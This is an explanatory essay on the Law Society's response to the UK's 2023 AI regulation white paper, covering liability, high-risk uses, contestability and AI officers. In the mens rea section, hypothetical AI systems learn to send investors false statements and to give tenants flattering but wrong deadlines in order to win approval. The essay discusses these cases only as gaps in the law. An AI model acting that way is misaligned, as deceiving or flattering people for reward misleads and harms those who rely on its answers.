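# The Law Society of England and Wales on UK AI regulation: its response to the 2023 white paper and its later calls

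## March 2023: the white paper and the body that answered it

In June 2023 the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors, asked the UK government to legislate for the most dangerous uses of artificial intelligence and to write explicit rules on who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. When this is unclear in advance, an injured person may not know whom to sue, and a company may struggle to buy insurance. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, has pointed out that projects can then fail to start because they can't get insurance, and people who suffer harm can go without help or need it at public expense.

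On 29 March 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper to which the Law Society responded. A white paper is a document in which ministers set out a policy, often inviting comment before they ask Parliament to act. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, proposed that existing regulators apply five principles to AI, at first without new legislation. The government had proposed an earlier version in July 2022 and received more than 130 responses.

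### Five principles and the regulators who would apply them

Ministers described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of writing a legal definition. An adaptive system learns from data, often finding patterns people cannot discern, and may do things its programmers never envisaged, so its results are hard to explain. An autonomous system can make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, so it is hard to say who is responsible for them.

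Regulators were to judge the use of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A program that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk even inside a power station, and a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop does not need the rules that a similar chatbot would need in medical diagnosis. The five principles, which the government based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), were to guide those judgements:

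- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations behind them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
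- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, with clear lines of responsibility across the AI lifecycle, which runs from design and training through sale and deployment to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

These principles were non-statutory, meaning that they were government policy without an Act of Parliament behind them. They might change how a regulator behaved, but ignoring them would not in itself break the law, and any enforcement would have to come through powers that regulators already held. The UK government gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. The equality and data protection regulators would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance,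 which would cover matters such as how to detect bias and how a rejected candidate could complain. If the software did discriminate, the candidate's claim would still rest on the Equality Act 2010 and not on the fairness principle. The government acknowledged that its initial approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress".

Regulators would also have to settle conflicts between the principles. For instance, checking whether an algorithm treats groups fairly may require sensitive personal data. The government left each regulator to decide which consideration should take priority in its own field.

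The government decided against creating a new AI regulator because ministers thought it would add complexity and probably conflict with existing expert bodies. They accepted that someone had to monitor the whole field, and kept that job in central government. Officials would evaluate the framework's performance, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and help regulators apply the principles consistently. They would also educate businesses and the public, promote compatibility with other countries' rules, and support a "sandbox", in which regulators help companies bring novel products to market. The government conceded that many regulators had potential gaps in AI expertise and asked whether a shared team of specialists would help.

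Ministers still expected to introduce one piece of legislation, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. It would follow an initial non-statutory period, "when parliamentary time allows". Some regulators had complained that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, and some respondents in 2022 had feared that the whole scheme would be unenforceable. The duty addressed the first concern better than the second, because it would have bound regulators and not the companies that build or use AI, and a regulator that had properly considered a principle could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. They set no date for it, and left any thresholds for further intervention to a later consultation.

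### Why ministers wanted to start without an Act

The government called the existing law a "complex patchwork" and reported that businesses found the lack of cross-sector rules confusing and bad for confidence. It wanted the new framework to make it easy for anyone developing or using AI to know what the rules are, who enforces them and how to comply. Lawyers call this legal certainty, meaning that people can work out beforehand what the law requires of them and what will happen if they don't comply. The Law Society also wanted legal certainty, but it disagreed with the government over whether legislation should come early or late.

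Ministers had a serious case for delaying legislation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had exceeded expectations over the previous four years, and researchers did not agree on how they worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. An Act drafted in the spring of 2023 would have had to fix definitions and duties despite that disagreement. Regulators can revise their guidance as the technology changes, whereas changing an Act generally means going back to Parliament. Sir Patrick Vallance, who had reviewed the regulation of digital technologies for the government, had warned that rushed attempts to regulate AI could stifle innovation, but also that the government had only a short time to provide a clear regulatory environment. Ministers hoped that principles without a statute would address both warnings.

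Cost was also a concern. Almost 90% of businesses in the UK's AI sector were small or micro firms, which have less to spend on their products if they must hire lawyers and compliance staff. Regulators had told the government that a proper assessment of AI risk should include the harm from failing to use AI. In heavy industry or personal healthcare, for example, a useful system might prevent injuries.

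AI would also remain subject to existing law while the government waited. The Equality Act and data protection, product safety and consumer law already applied, and Parliament could amend any of them once evidence showed a gap. At its strongest, the argument was that the country could legislate later with better knowledge and would lose little by waiting. That depends on officials noticing the gaps promptly and on Parliament finding time to close them. It also depends on who bears the loss in the meantime, and the industry support that ministers cited is weak evidence on that point.

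### Liability: the decision ministers put off

One of the government's examples shows how difficult it can be to decide who pays when AI causes harm. In it, an automated triage system, which assesses symptoms and recommends treatment, gives a patient the wrong advice and the patient's health suffers.

The patient would most likely claim compensation in negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused the injury. To decide causation, a court normally asks whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's fault. In some cases it is enough that the fault made a material contribution to the damage, an approach that the law firm Mishcon de Reya discussed in connection with AI in *AI and liability* (2026).

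With AI, each step can be hard to prove. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the triage product, and a hospital may have used it, while a doctor may or may not have checked the answer. Each can blame another. If nobody can work out why the system gave its advice, the patient may be unable to show that anyone was careless, or that more care would have changed the result.

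Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product is strictly liable for the injury it causes, so the injured person does not have to prove fault. Where strict liability does not apply, the patient must prove negligence, including causation. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Society's magazine, a government-sponsored group of legal experts found in July 2026 that the common law was well placed to cope with claims over AI, but warned that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

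The UK government knew about much of this. It listed "unclear liability" as the regulatory problem in the triage example, and accepted that nobody yet knew whether consumer law would protect people adequately where AI was involved, or how far tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) would fill the gap. It also stated a sensible general rule, that legal responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to identify, assess and reduce the risk. But it declined to apply the rule, saying it was "too soon to make decisions about liability". Its concern was that placing liability on businesses that merely use AI might deter them from adopting it, while placing it on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build products, would make those developers answer for uses they had not chosen. The government promised to consult experts, including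 lawyers, and to consider stepping in if existing law shared out responsibility unfairly.

Some respondents to the 2022 paper had already asked for more than this, arguing that a clear allocation of responsibility would make enforcement effective and encourage investment. Ministers replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors. This conflated regulatory duties with liability to compensate. A regulator can decide which company must test a system or keep records, and can penalise a company that fails to do so. But the courts generally decide, under contract and tort law, whether an injured patient receives compensation and from whom. Guidance on the five principles would not settle those questions, though a court might consider it when deciding what reasonable care required.

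### The consultation and the Law Society

The government invited comments for 12 weeks, until 21 June 2023. Its questions included whether existing routes to redress were adequate, whether a duty of due regard would strengthen regulators' mandates, and whether applying the principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility fairly. According to its *AI regulation* (2023) consultation page, the UK government received 409 responses, and ministers replied in February 2024. The Law Gazette reported that the Law Society's response ran to 48 pages and called for a blend of adaptable regulation and firm legislation.

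The Law Society represents solicitors, the lawyers most people and companies in England and Wales go to first for advice, contracts, house purchases and the preparation of court cases. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses and disciplines them. It exists to protect the public and regulates more than 200,000 solicitors, according to its *How we work*. Under the white paper's scheme, the SRA, not the Law Society, would apply the five principles to solicitors and their firms.

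The Law Society and the SRA are easy to confuse, partly because their legal relationship is unusual. The Legal Services Act 2007 names the Law Society as an "approved regulator", and the Law Society wholly owns the SRA, which is a company. The Legal Services Board, which oversees all the legal regulators, requires the Law Society to keep representation and regulation separate, so the Law Society has delegated regulation to the SRA. Under a protocol agreed by the two bodies and published by the SRA (2022), the Law Society may seek to intervene in regulation only in exceptional circumstances and with the Board's approval. The law firm Collyer Bristow nonetheless covered the Law Society's response under the title *Regulators respond to government's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation white paper*, which could lead readers to mistake a representative body's lobbying for a regulator's account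 of how it planned to act.

The Law Society lobbies for a mixture of aims and was open about this in its response. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon, in *The Law Society response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation*, quoted its stated purpose of safeguarding the rule of law in the interests of the public and the client. The rule of law is the principle that everyone, including the government, must answer to the law. The Law Society also listed access to justice (people's practical ability to get legal help and have a dispute decided), diversity, international practice and support for "our members businesses".

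The Law Society does have a business interest. Its main oversight body is a council of 97 solicitors, according to its *Our governance* page, and most of the Society's income comes from the annual fee that solicitors pay to practise. Solicitors must contribute even if they choose not to be members, according to the Legal Futures article *Law Society seeks extra £1.76m from solicitors to fund activities*. The commercial law firm Macfarlanes wrote in *Approaching AI in the legal sector* that it had worked with the Law Society on the response. Lubna Shuja, then the Society's president, presented the recommendations as "bringing clarity for our members" in the press release *Legal sector must play an integral role in the advancement and regulation*.

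It is less clear whether that interest favours new rules. A firm that relies on an AI tool to research a client's case may be liable to the client when the tool is wrong, and would gain from rules that shifted some of the loss to the tool's developer. Firms that advise technology companies would earn fees from a new Act, but they also earn fees when the law is unclear, because clients pay for legal opinions and for the litigation that follows. The request that the government "harness" the profession's expertise looks the most self-serving of the recommendations. The Law Society was better placed than most respondents to comment on liability, because solicitors have to tell injured clients whether there is anyone worth suing.

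## June 2023: the case for legislation alongside principles

The Law Society published its response on 27 June 2023, calling for a "blended approach" of non-statutory principles for many uses of AI and legislation for the most dangerous ones. It said letting each regulator adapt the principles to its own field was pragmatic, but it wanted legislation where AI posed high risks, had dangerous capabilities or was very likely to cause significant harm, as the law firm B P Collins recorded in *The UK's White Paper*. The Law Society gave its main recommendations in a public summary and a press release, and Whittaker and the Law Gazette reported more detail from the 48-page response.

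The Law Society was also wary of too much legislation. According to Collyer Bristow, it said the duty of due regard that ministers were considering should not be too restrictive, because AI was advancing quickly.

### High-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities

A high-risk context is a use of AI whose setting makes serious harm likely. Whittaker listed the Law Society's examples:

- the system takes effect immediately, without human review;
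- the AI is carrying out a regulated activity;
- the AI significantly influences human rights;
- the AI presents substantial harm, whether potential or actual.

The Law Society also wanted the vulnerability of the people affected to count.

A dangerous capability is something the system can do, whatever the setting. The white paper warned, for example, that language models let hackers with little skill run phishing campaigns that deliver malicious software. On dangerous capabilities, the Law Society moved furthest from the government's focus on uses. The Professional Standards Authority, a regulator in the health sector, told ministers that this focus could leave a policy gap, B P Collins reported. The UK government partly agreed. It wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit and suggested that developers might one day have to report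 models above a certain size, but it still considered specific action premature.

The Law Society wanted legislation to bar some uses of AI altogether. In its press release, it said the law should establish where AI is "unacceptable" and where it should not make "zero-sum decisions". In a zero-sum decision, one person's gain is another's loss, as when software picks one tenant from thirty applicants. Taken literally, the phrase covers most hiring but leaves out a wrong medical diagnosis, which harms the patient and benefits nobody. The Law Society restated its position in October 2023, before the government's international summit on AI safety. According to Burges Salmon's *AI Safety Summit*, it now wanted the law to indicate where AI should not be "central in decision-making", which describes the problem better.

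### The tests applied to a benefits claim

Suppose a government department uses software to compare benefit claimants' declared earnings with their tax records, and the software stops a claimant's payments when the two do not match. The software meets the test of immediate effect because the payments stop at once, without anyone checking first. If it sent mismatches to an official instead, whether it met the test would depend on what the official did with them. An official who approves several hundred a day is barely reviewing them, which is one reason the Law Society also wanted a definition of meaningful human intervention.

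The regulated-activity test fits this example badly. "Regulated activity" usually means work that needs a regulator's permission, such as advising on investments, and a department needs no such permission to pay benefits. The human rights test fits better, because UK courts generally treat a benefit someone is legally entitled to as a possession protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. Software that wrongly flagged one ethnic group more than others would also raise a discrimination issue. The harm is substantial if the claimant can't pay the rent, and many claimants are ill, disabled or poor. If meeting one test is enough, as the Law Society's wording suggests, this software is high risk.

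The test of immediate effect also covers software that needs no special law, such as a spam filter or a program that approves straightforward claims overnight. Both act without human review, and people are better off for it. A lack of review makes mistakes harder to catch but doesn't determine how harmful they are. A statute would work better if it treated the lack of review as an aggravating factor, weighed alongside the effect on rights and the likely harm.

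The benefits example also shows a weakness in relying on regulators. JUSTICE (2023), a cross-party law reform and human rights organisation, pointed out in its response to the white paper that public bodies often decide people's entitlements outside any regulator's remit. The claimant could still challenge the public body through the ordinary routes, but could not sue for a breach of the five principles. The data protection and equality regulators have powers over government departments, so the gap is only partial.

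### One principle, several regulators

The Law Society also wanted more than principles for the sake of legal certainty. Each regulator could interpret the same principle differently, and the UK government wrote that some variation was "to be expected and encouraged". Ministers promised to help resolve discrepancies that had a significant impact on innovation, which would help a company that faced contradictory demands. But this promise might not help a job applicant who received a worse explanation from a recruiter than a borrower received from a bank, because that difference need not slow innovation.

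In a complaint highlighted by Collyer Bristow, the Law Society argued that the white paper gave regulators too much discretion over AI decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, which could cause uncertainty across sectors. Regulators were expected only to "consider the suitability" of making the operator justify such a decision. Data protection law was firmer because it already let people ask for human intervention in some automated decisions.

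In one of the government's fictional examples, an insurer designs an algorithm to set premiums but delays the product because it can't tell how to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. Ministers expected joint guidance from the regulators to solve this, but their plan did not oblige regulators to agree. Ministers themselves had warned that some regulators might stretch their remits to fill gaps, adding to the confusion.

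The Law Society asked how the government would deal with discrepancies. It wanted the principles to follow existing data protection norms and, according to Collyer Bristow, wanted legal definitions of terms such as "transparency". Definitions would solve only part of the problem, because two regulators can apply the same definition to a mortgage and to a medical scan and reasonably reach different answers. When their demands conflict, a business needs someone with the authority to settle the matter, and the Law Society did not propose anyone in its summary. The Institution of Engineering and Technology asked more directly for an oversight body to coordinate guidance, B P Collins reported.

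### Alignment with the EU and a common definition of AI

The Law Society also worried about solicitors who work under several countries' laws. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that would set duties according to risk and prohibit certain practices, and the EU was still drafting it. The Law Society wanted the UK to align with the EU while staying attractive to investors. It said that divergence from EU and US rules "adds complexity for law firms" (quoted in Gazette.ie, *Britain urged not to diverge from EU on AI rules*, 2023).

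If UK and EU rules differ, a law firm that uses one AI tool to review contracts in London and Paris must find out for each office whether the law treats the tool as AI, what records to keep and what to tell clients. It can then run two sets of procedures and train staff in both, or apply the stricter rules everywhere. ACCA, the accountants' professional body, predicted in its own response that some businesses would follow the more prescriptive foreign law, according to Collyer Bristow. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that the UK's lighter approach "may not even matter" with the EU legislating too. If so, a firm with many European clients gains little from British flexibility. The Law Society represents solicitors in such firms, but also in high-street firms with no foreign clients, where alignment with EU rules could add obligations and save nothing.

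In June 2023 it was also hard to say what the UK should align with. EU lawmakers had just agreed amendments on biometric surveillance and AI-generated content, but did not reach a provisional deal on the whole AI Act until December. The US had no general AI statute, so the UK could hardly match both closely. Nine days before the Law Society responded, the Law Gazette's *How not to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that lawyers saw drawbacks in the EU's detailed framework. The Law Society's October recommendations were easier to act on because they asked the government to emulate the EU's limits on unacceptable uses, which a UK Act could do without adopting the rest of the EU's framework.

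The Law Society also wanted the UK's definition of AI to match an international benchmark. Whittaker reported that it suggested the definition used by the OECD or the one associated with the National Security and Investment Act. The OECD is an obvious choice, since the five principles already drew on its work. The Act is an odd choice for an international benchmark because it is a British law for screening takeovers and investments, and its definition of AI helps identify which deals investors must report to the government.

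Ministers had avoided a strict definition of AI because they thought it would date quickly. A comment article in the Law Gazette called it sensible to avoid that "philosophical quagmire", and the law firm Osborne Clarke, quoted by The Stack, saw the malleability of the UK's approach as its advantage. But ministers could do without a definition only because they were not creating general rules for AI. Once an Act bans a practice or attaches a duty to it, companies need to know whether their software is covered. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, which suggests that definitions do go out of date, but also that an international body can update them.

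The Law Society also asked for clarity on procurement practices, a clear government position on intellectual property and AI, and targeted support for small and medium-sized businesses.

### Telling people when the state uses AI

The Law Society wanted the law to require transparency throughout government and public services. In a passage quoted by the Law Gazette, it wrote that every citizen should know "when and how decisions affecting them are made or informed by AI systems". The word "informed" would cover software that only advises an official. The benefit claimant in the example above may not think to question the software's data if they don't know software was involved, and they cannot take the claim to a different government.

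JUSTICE called transparency a "gateway" principle for this reason, and wanted public bodies to list their AI systems in a mandatory register. It cited a register compiled by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Most of the government tools on that register had low transparency ratings, and the researchers had needed freedom of information requests to find or understand more than three quarters of the tools. This supports a legal duty better than any general argument about trust, because it suggests that departments were not volunteering the information.

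Notice alone would not always reveal a problem. JUSTICE gave the example of live facial recognition software that deletes the faces of people who do not trigger an alert. This protects their privacy, but without those records nobody can assess whether the system is biased overall. JUSTICE therefore wanted transparency about design and testing too. The Law Society proposed a due diligence system that would make organisations identify, track and manage AI risks, but records that an organisation kept to itself would not help outsiders. A department could also object that publishing exactly how it detects fraud would help people evade detection, which is a reason to withhold some technical detail but hardly to hide that the software exists.

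### Interpretability, accessibility and privilege

The Law Society wanted to add interpretability to the principle of transparency and explainability. Whittaker explained that when a system makes a wrong prediction, people should be able to learn why the decision was wrong and also find the error in the decision-making mechanism. In the benefits example, an explanation might show that the software had treated a one-off payment of arrears as regular income. Interpretability would let engineers find the cause and correct it for everyone.

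The Law Society's proposal overlapped with the white paper, which defined explainability as the extent to which people can "access, interpret and understand" how a system decides, but it was more demanding. Ministers acknowledged that an AI system's logic could not always be explained in a way humans could follow, so a strict legal requirement would have kept some accurate systems out of use. Excluding them may be right for benefits decisions but wrong for a cancer scan that doctors can check by other means.

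The Law Society suggested adding accessibility alongside fairness, using the Financial Conduct Authority's accessibility requirement. It observed that fairness, as data protection law defines it, does not require companies to design products that disabled people can use. The Equality Act already requires service providers to adjust their services for disabled customers, so the addition would matter most for developers who sell software to those providers and never deal with the customers directly.

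The Law Society also wanted any future regulation to protect legal professional privilege, the rule that lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers from courts and investigators. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so a solicitor who puts a client's papers into an AI tool may put that privilege at risk if the supplier can read or reuse them. Regulation could also put privilege at risk, because a regulator checking how a law firm's tool reached an answer might ask for records containing the client's questions. Records that explain the answer better may also reveal more confidential information. Protecting privilege benefits solicitors, who sell confidential advice, although the privilege belongs to the client.

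### The government's case for flexibility, and other respondents

The Law Society and the government were closer than they sounded. Ministers refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors, and the Law Society's tests also mostly concern particular uses. They disagreed over who would decide that a use was too dangerous, and whether that decision would be binding. Under the white paper, a regulator could decide that a use was too dangerous and still lack the power to stop it, whereas a ban in an Act would bind every company.

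Ministers feared that an Act would soon be out of date. Parliament could reduce that risk by setting the criteria for high-risk uses in the Act and letting ministers amend the list of those uses through secondary legislation, which takes less parliamentary time. The EU's draft AI Act had a similar arrangement. But ministers would gain powers that Parliament scrutinises only lightly. The white paper also described a case that regulators could not resolve alone. The existing system kept roads safe by licensing human drivers, so it did not fit self-driving vehicles.

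The Law Society's definitions are a weaker part of its case. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a credit score "significantly" influences a human right, or when potential harm becomes "substantial". The Law Society asked the government to define high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities, which left the hardest drafting to a government that thought it was too early to legislate. It did not say in its summary whether the company or a regulator would classify a system, or whether anyone would have to reclassify it when it gained new abilities. An Act with those gaps might leave businesses little more certain than the five principles did, at least until the courts had decided some cases.

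Other respondents disagreed about how much law was necessary. The Competition and Markets Authority supported starting without a statute, according to B P Collins. JUSTICE considered a statutory duty essential and argued that it would not be "rigid" because regulators would still apply general principles in context. It cited a survey in which 62% of adults said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, which is evidence of public demand but not of which laws would work. JUSTICE also hoped that a duty would oblige those who build and use AI to act responsibly, but the duty ministers had in mind would have applied only to regulators.

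Five academics at the University of Bristol rejected much more of the plan. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, Sanchez-Graells and colleagues (2023) called the principles-based approach "undeliverable" and accused ministers of deregulation. They argued that the minimal legislation ministers were considering would not equip regulators to enforce such general principles. The scheme would also, they said, leave the "complex patchwork" of existing law unresolved. They objected too that the government had not mapped what regulators could already do. This objection also affects the Law Society's proposal, because an Act limited to high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities would leave every other use of AI to those regulators.

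## June 2023: liability, accountability and redress for AI harms

An Act that bans particular uses of AI doesn't settle who is liable when a permitted use goes wrong. The Law Society told ministers that there was an "urgent need" for "explicit regulations delineating liability across the AI lifecycle", in a passage that Whittaker quoted. It also wanted guidelines on when an organisation would be responsible for what an AI system produces.

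The Law Society was thinking mainly of LawTech, software that provides or supports legal services, and it linked liability to access to justice. It thought AI might bring legal help to people who go without it. About 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional support, often because of the cost, according to the Legal Services Board (2026). These people are likely to rely on a cheap AI tool, and they can least afford to sue if it is wrong. Unclear liability could also reduce the supply of tools, because a law centre may decide not to offer one if it can't tell how much a wrong answer might cost. Protecting users and encouraging supply may require different rules, since making the law centre pay for every wrong answer would make its users safer but might lead it to withdraw the tool.

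### A tenant, a wrong deadline and three possible defendants

Suppose that in 2023 Ruth rented a room in a shared house in England for £600 a month, and her landlord lacked the licence the law required. A tribunal could order the landlord to repay up to 12 months' rent, or £7,200, if Ruth applied within 12 months of the offence.

Ruth pays £40 to a law firm, Moss & Hale, for a service in which an AI tool answers housing questions under the firm's name. Quillmark sells the tool, which runs on a language model developed by another company, Orrin. The tool gives her a deadline of six years, the usual limit for a claim in contract. No solicitor reads the answer. Ruth applies two years after moving out, and the tribunal rejects her application because it is late.

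Moss & Hale is the easiest to sue because Ruth is its client, so it owes her a duty of care. Using AI is unlikely to change that, according to the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI* (2023). Under the test in Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution*, she must prove that Moss & Hale fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner. A solicitor who had personally told her the limit was six years would almost certainly have failed that test, because the correct limit is in an Act and takes minutes to check. But the firm may reply that it chose the tool carefully and tested it on thousands of questions. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in healthcare, where a provider that used a diagnostic system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably might not be negligent.

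Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, but this rule fits AI badly because the law does not treat an AI system as a person. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) suggests using non-delegable duties, under which a firm remains responsible for work it has handed over. Even then, Ruth would normally have to show that somebody had been careless.

She must also prove that she would have applied on time if she had known the deadline. The court would then normally reduce her compensation to reflect the chance that she would have lost anyway. If it thought she had a 60% chance of recovering the full £7,200, she would receive £4,320.

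Ruth's case would be weaker if she had used a free chatbot on the firm's website without becoming a client. She would then have to show that the firm had taken responsibility for the answer, perhaps despite a notice calling it general information. In a comparable Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars. Jasper Wong noted in *Counsel* magazine that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty of care. The decision does not bind English courts. Because it concerned a company using a chatbot with its own customers, it helps Ruth more against Moss & Hale than against Quillmark or Orrin.

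Quillmark's contract is with the firm, so Ruth must first prove that Quillmark owed her a duty of care. This is difficult because her loss is purely financial, and English courts are cautious about imposing duties to prevent such losses. Wong argued that a chatbot provider probably owes its users a duty over negligent statements, and that the extent of the duty would depend heavily on how the provider had described the product. If Quillmark advertised "reliable answers for tenants", that would help Ruth. Quillmark might respond that it sold a tool and that the customer bore the risk. According to Barrister Magazine's *When AI Lies*, this defence is commercially convenient but fits poorly with products designed to look reliable and complete.

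Ruth must then prove that Quillmark was careless, and one wrong answer may not be enough. Nobody has settled how often a legal tool can be wrong and still count as competently built. Smakman (2025) pointed out in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* that a developer's failure to prevent invented legal information might not breach the standard of care. Quillmark could also blame Moss & Hale for failing to check the answer.

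Orrin is the hardest to sue. It has no contract with Ruth and may not have known that anyone would use its model for housing law. It would struggle to argue that a wrong answer was unforeseeable, because language models are known for producing them. But Ruth would still need to prove duty, carelessness and causation, and the fault might lie elsewhere. The SLSA, an association of academics who study law and society, has published an account of AI-supported advice in which developers configure prompts, product managers shape the choice of sources and search tools rank the material. Any of those steps could have given the model a page on contract law.

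To find out what happened, Ruth would probably need an expert and access to technical records that Quillmark and Orrin might protect as trade secrets. She couldn't rely on the model's own explanation, because that might be wrong too. The expert could easily cost more than £7,200. Claims of up to £10,000 also normally go through a small claims procedure, in which even the winner recovers little of what they spent on lawyers. Ruth may therefore have a good claim that isn't worth bringing. If she does sue, the defendants might argue that she should have checked the deadline herself, although she paid for the service because she didn't know the law.

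Explicit rules could make her claim much simpler, depending on their content. The government suggested that responsibility should fall on whoever can best identify and reduce the risk. That test doesn't produce a clear answer here, because Orrin can make its model more accurate, Quillmark can connect the tool to current legislation, and Moss & Hale can check dates. Macfarlanes, which worked on the Law Society's response, wrote that those operating AI systems should ultimately remain responsible. Under that approach, Ruth would sue Moss & Hale, and the firm would try to recover the money from Quillmark under their contract. That would suit Ruth, but a small firm could bear the whole loss if the contract capped Quillmark's liability.

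### Contesting decisions and the missing definition

The Law Gazette reported that the Law Society considered the existing ways to contest AI decisions and get redress inadequate, mainly because the law did not clearly define terms such as "meaningful human intervention". According to Collyer Bristow, the Society also wanted legislation to clarify how people could challenge AI and what remedies they could obtain.

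In 2023 the data protection rights to ask for human intervention and to contest a decision covered only decisions made solely by automated means that had legal or similarly significant effects. If a token check by an employee counted as human intervention, an organisation could say that its decision was not solely automated and that the rights didn't apply. If they did apply, the organisation might offer a token check as the remedy.

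Suppose Moss & Hale also uses the tool to choose which tenants to represent, and rejection affects a tenant significantly enough for these rights to apply. The tool rejects Ruth, and a paralegal confirms the rejection without reading her account. A useful definition would require the paralegal to read her account and to have the time and authority to accept her case. It should also account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much compared with other sources of information. For government and public services, the Law Society wanted human review to be mandatory wherever AI had a substantial harmful effect.

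The definition would do little about Ruth's lost £7,200. The tool gave her advice but made no decision about her that a human reviewer could change. Data protection rights might not help her prove her case either. Smakman, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, noted that these rights give people general information about how a company uses their data but no account of how an assistant behaved in a particular case.

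The institute and the law firm AWO had examined a very similar situation, in which an AI assistant linked to a legal centre gave wrong advice on a housing or benefits claim. It was one of four hypothetical scenarios, and they found significant legal gaps in all of them. The scenarios show where claimants would struggle, but not how often claimants lose. Defining human intervention would not remove the obstacles they found, which included poor access to evidence and an unclear standard of care. The Law Society was probably right that a definition is important for people contesting decisions, but the lack of one is not the main problem for someone seeking compensation for bad advice.

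### Crimes and civil wrongs that depend on a state of mind

Many criminal offences require mens rea, Latin for a guilty mind. The prosecution must prove that the defendant did something forbidden and had a particular state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. For example, a witness who says something untrue in court commits perjury only if they knew it was false or did not believe it to be true. Some civil claims have a similar requirement. A claim for deceit requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

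AI systems have no mens rea in law, and nobody can prosecute or sue them because they are not legal persons. The Law Society recommended that the Law Commission or the government review the crimes and civil wrongs that depend on a mental state, and consider whether they should cover harm done through AI and how they would need to change.

The Law Commission later gave an example of the problem. A company uses an AI system to write to investors, and the system learns that false statements win more business and sends them without any human reading them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to bring about an investment agreement. But no employee knew about the statements, and to prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. Investors could therefore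 lose money to false statements without anyone having committed the offence.

In *When chatbots mislead*, Young (2026) sees a related difficulty in the civil law of misrepresentation, whose traditional principles depend on human intention and agency. The review would not affect Ruth's claim in negligence, which doesn't require a guilty mind, but it would matter if Quillmark had trained its tool on customer ratings and the tool had learned to give generous deadlines because tenants liked them. To succeed in deceit, Ruth would then have to show that someone whose state of mind counted as Quillmark's knew about the false answers or did not care whether they were true.

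Parliament could deal with such cases by making it an offence to fail to prevent the harm. The Bribery Act 2010 does this for companies whose associates pay bribes, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. A similar offence for AI would give companies a reason to check what their systems send out. But it could punish people or companies for harm they didn't know about, which the mens rea requirement is meant to prevent. Reviewing each offence separately is more sensible than making a general rule, because the reason for requiring knowledge in perjury may not apply to selling investments.

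### Checks inside the organisation

The Law Society also wanted organisations to prevent harm, and its most distinctive proposal was an AI officer. The Law Society's *Legal sector must play an integral role* proposes one for organisations "of a certain size, operating in high-risk areas", or developing systems with dangerous capabilities. This wording leaves it unclear whether a small firm doing high-risk work would need an officer. The Law Gazette read size and risk as alternatives, which would include Moss & Hale if its housing service counted as high risk. Collyer Bristow discussed which government department the officer would sit in, but the Law Society proposed a post inside each organisation.

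The officer would deal with the board and would need to understand the relevant law and ethics, data protection, technical standards and security. The Law Society also said that anyone overseeing an AI system should have the skills, resources and knowledge of the field to examine it, and the authority to question or override it.

At Moss & Hale, a good AI officer might test the tool on time limits before launch and have a solicitor check every answer that contains a date. That could have saved Ruth's claim. The solicitor would need to know housing law, because six years is a real time limit for a different kind of claim. The Law Gazette quoted a similar concern in June 2026, that a plausible but wrong clause is harder to spot than an invented one. Clients would also have to pay for the time spent checking. If a solicitor read every answer, the firm probably couldn't charge only £40, and some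 tenants would get no advice at all.

The Law Society's press release did not estimate what an AI officer would cost. A large company could hire someone, but a small firm would probably add the job to a partner's existing duties or pay a consultant. The post could then become a formality, with a busy partner approving tools based on the seller's assurances. The law requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, gives that officer access to senior management and forbids the organisation to dismiss them for doing their job. An AI officer without similar protection might hesitate to stop a profitable product.

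The partners might also make the officer a scapegoat if they launched the housing service against the officer's advice and it failed. The Law Society anticipated part of this problem, saying that collective responsibility for strategic and ethical decisions had to remain alongside the officer's expert advice. Appointing an officer would not end the firm's liability to Ruth. If the partners had ignored a written warning from the officer, the warning would help her prove negligence, although this might discourage officers from putting warnings in writing.

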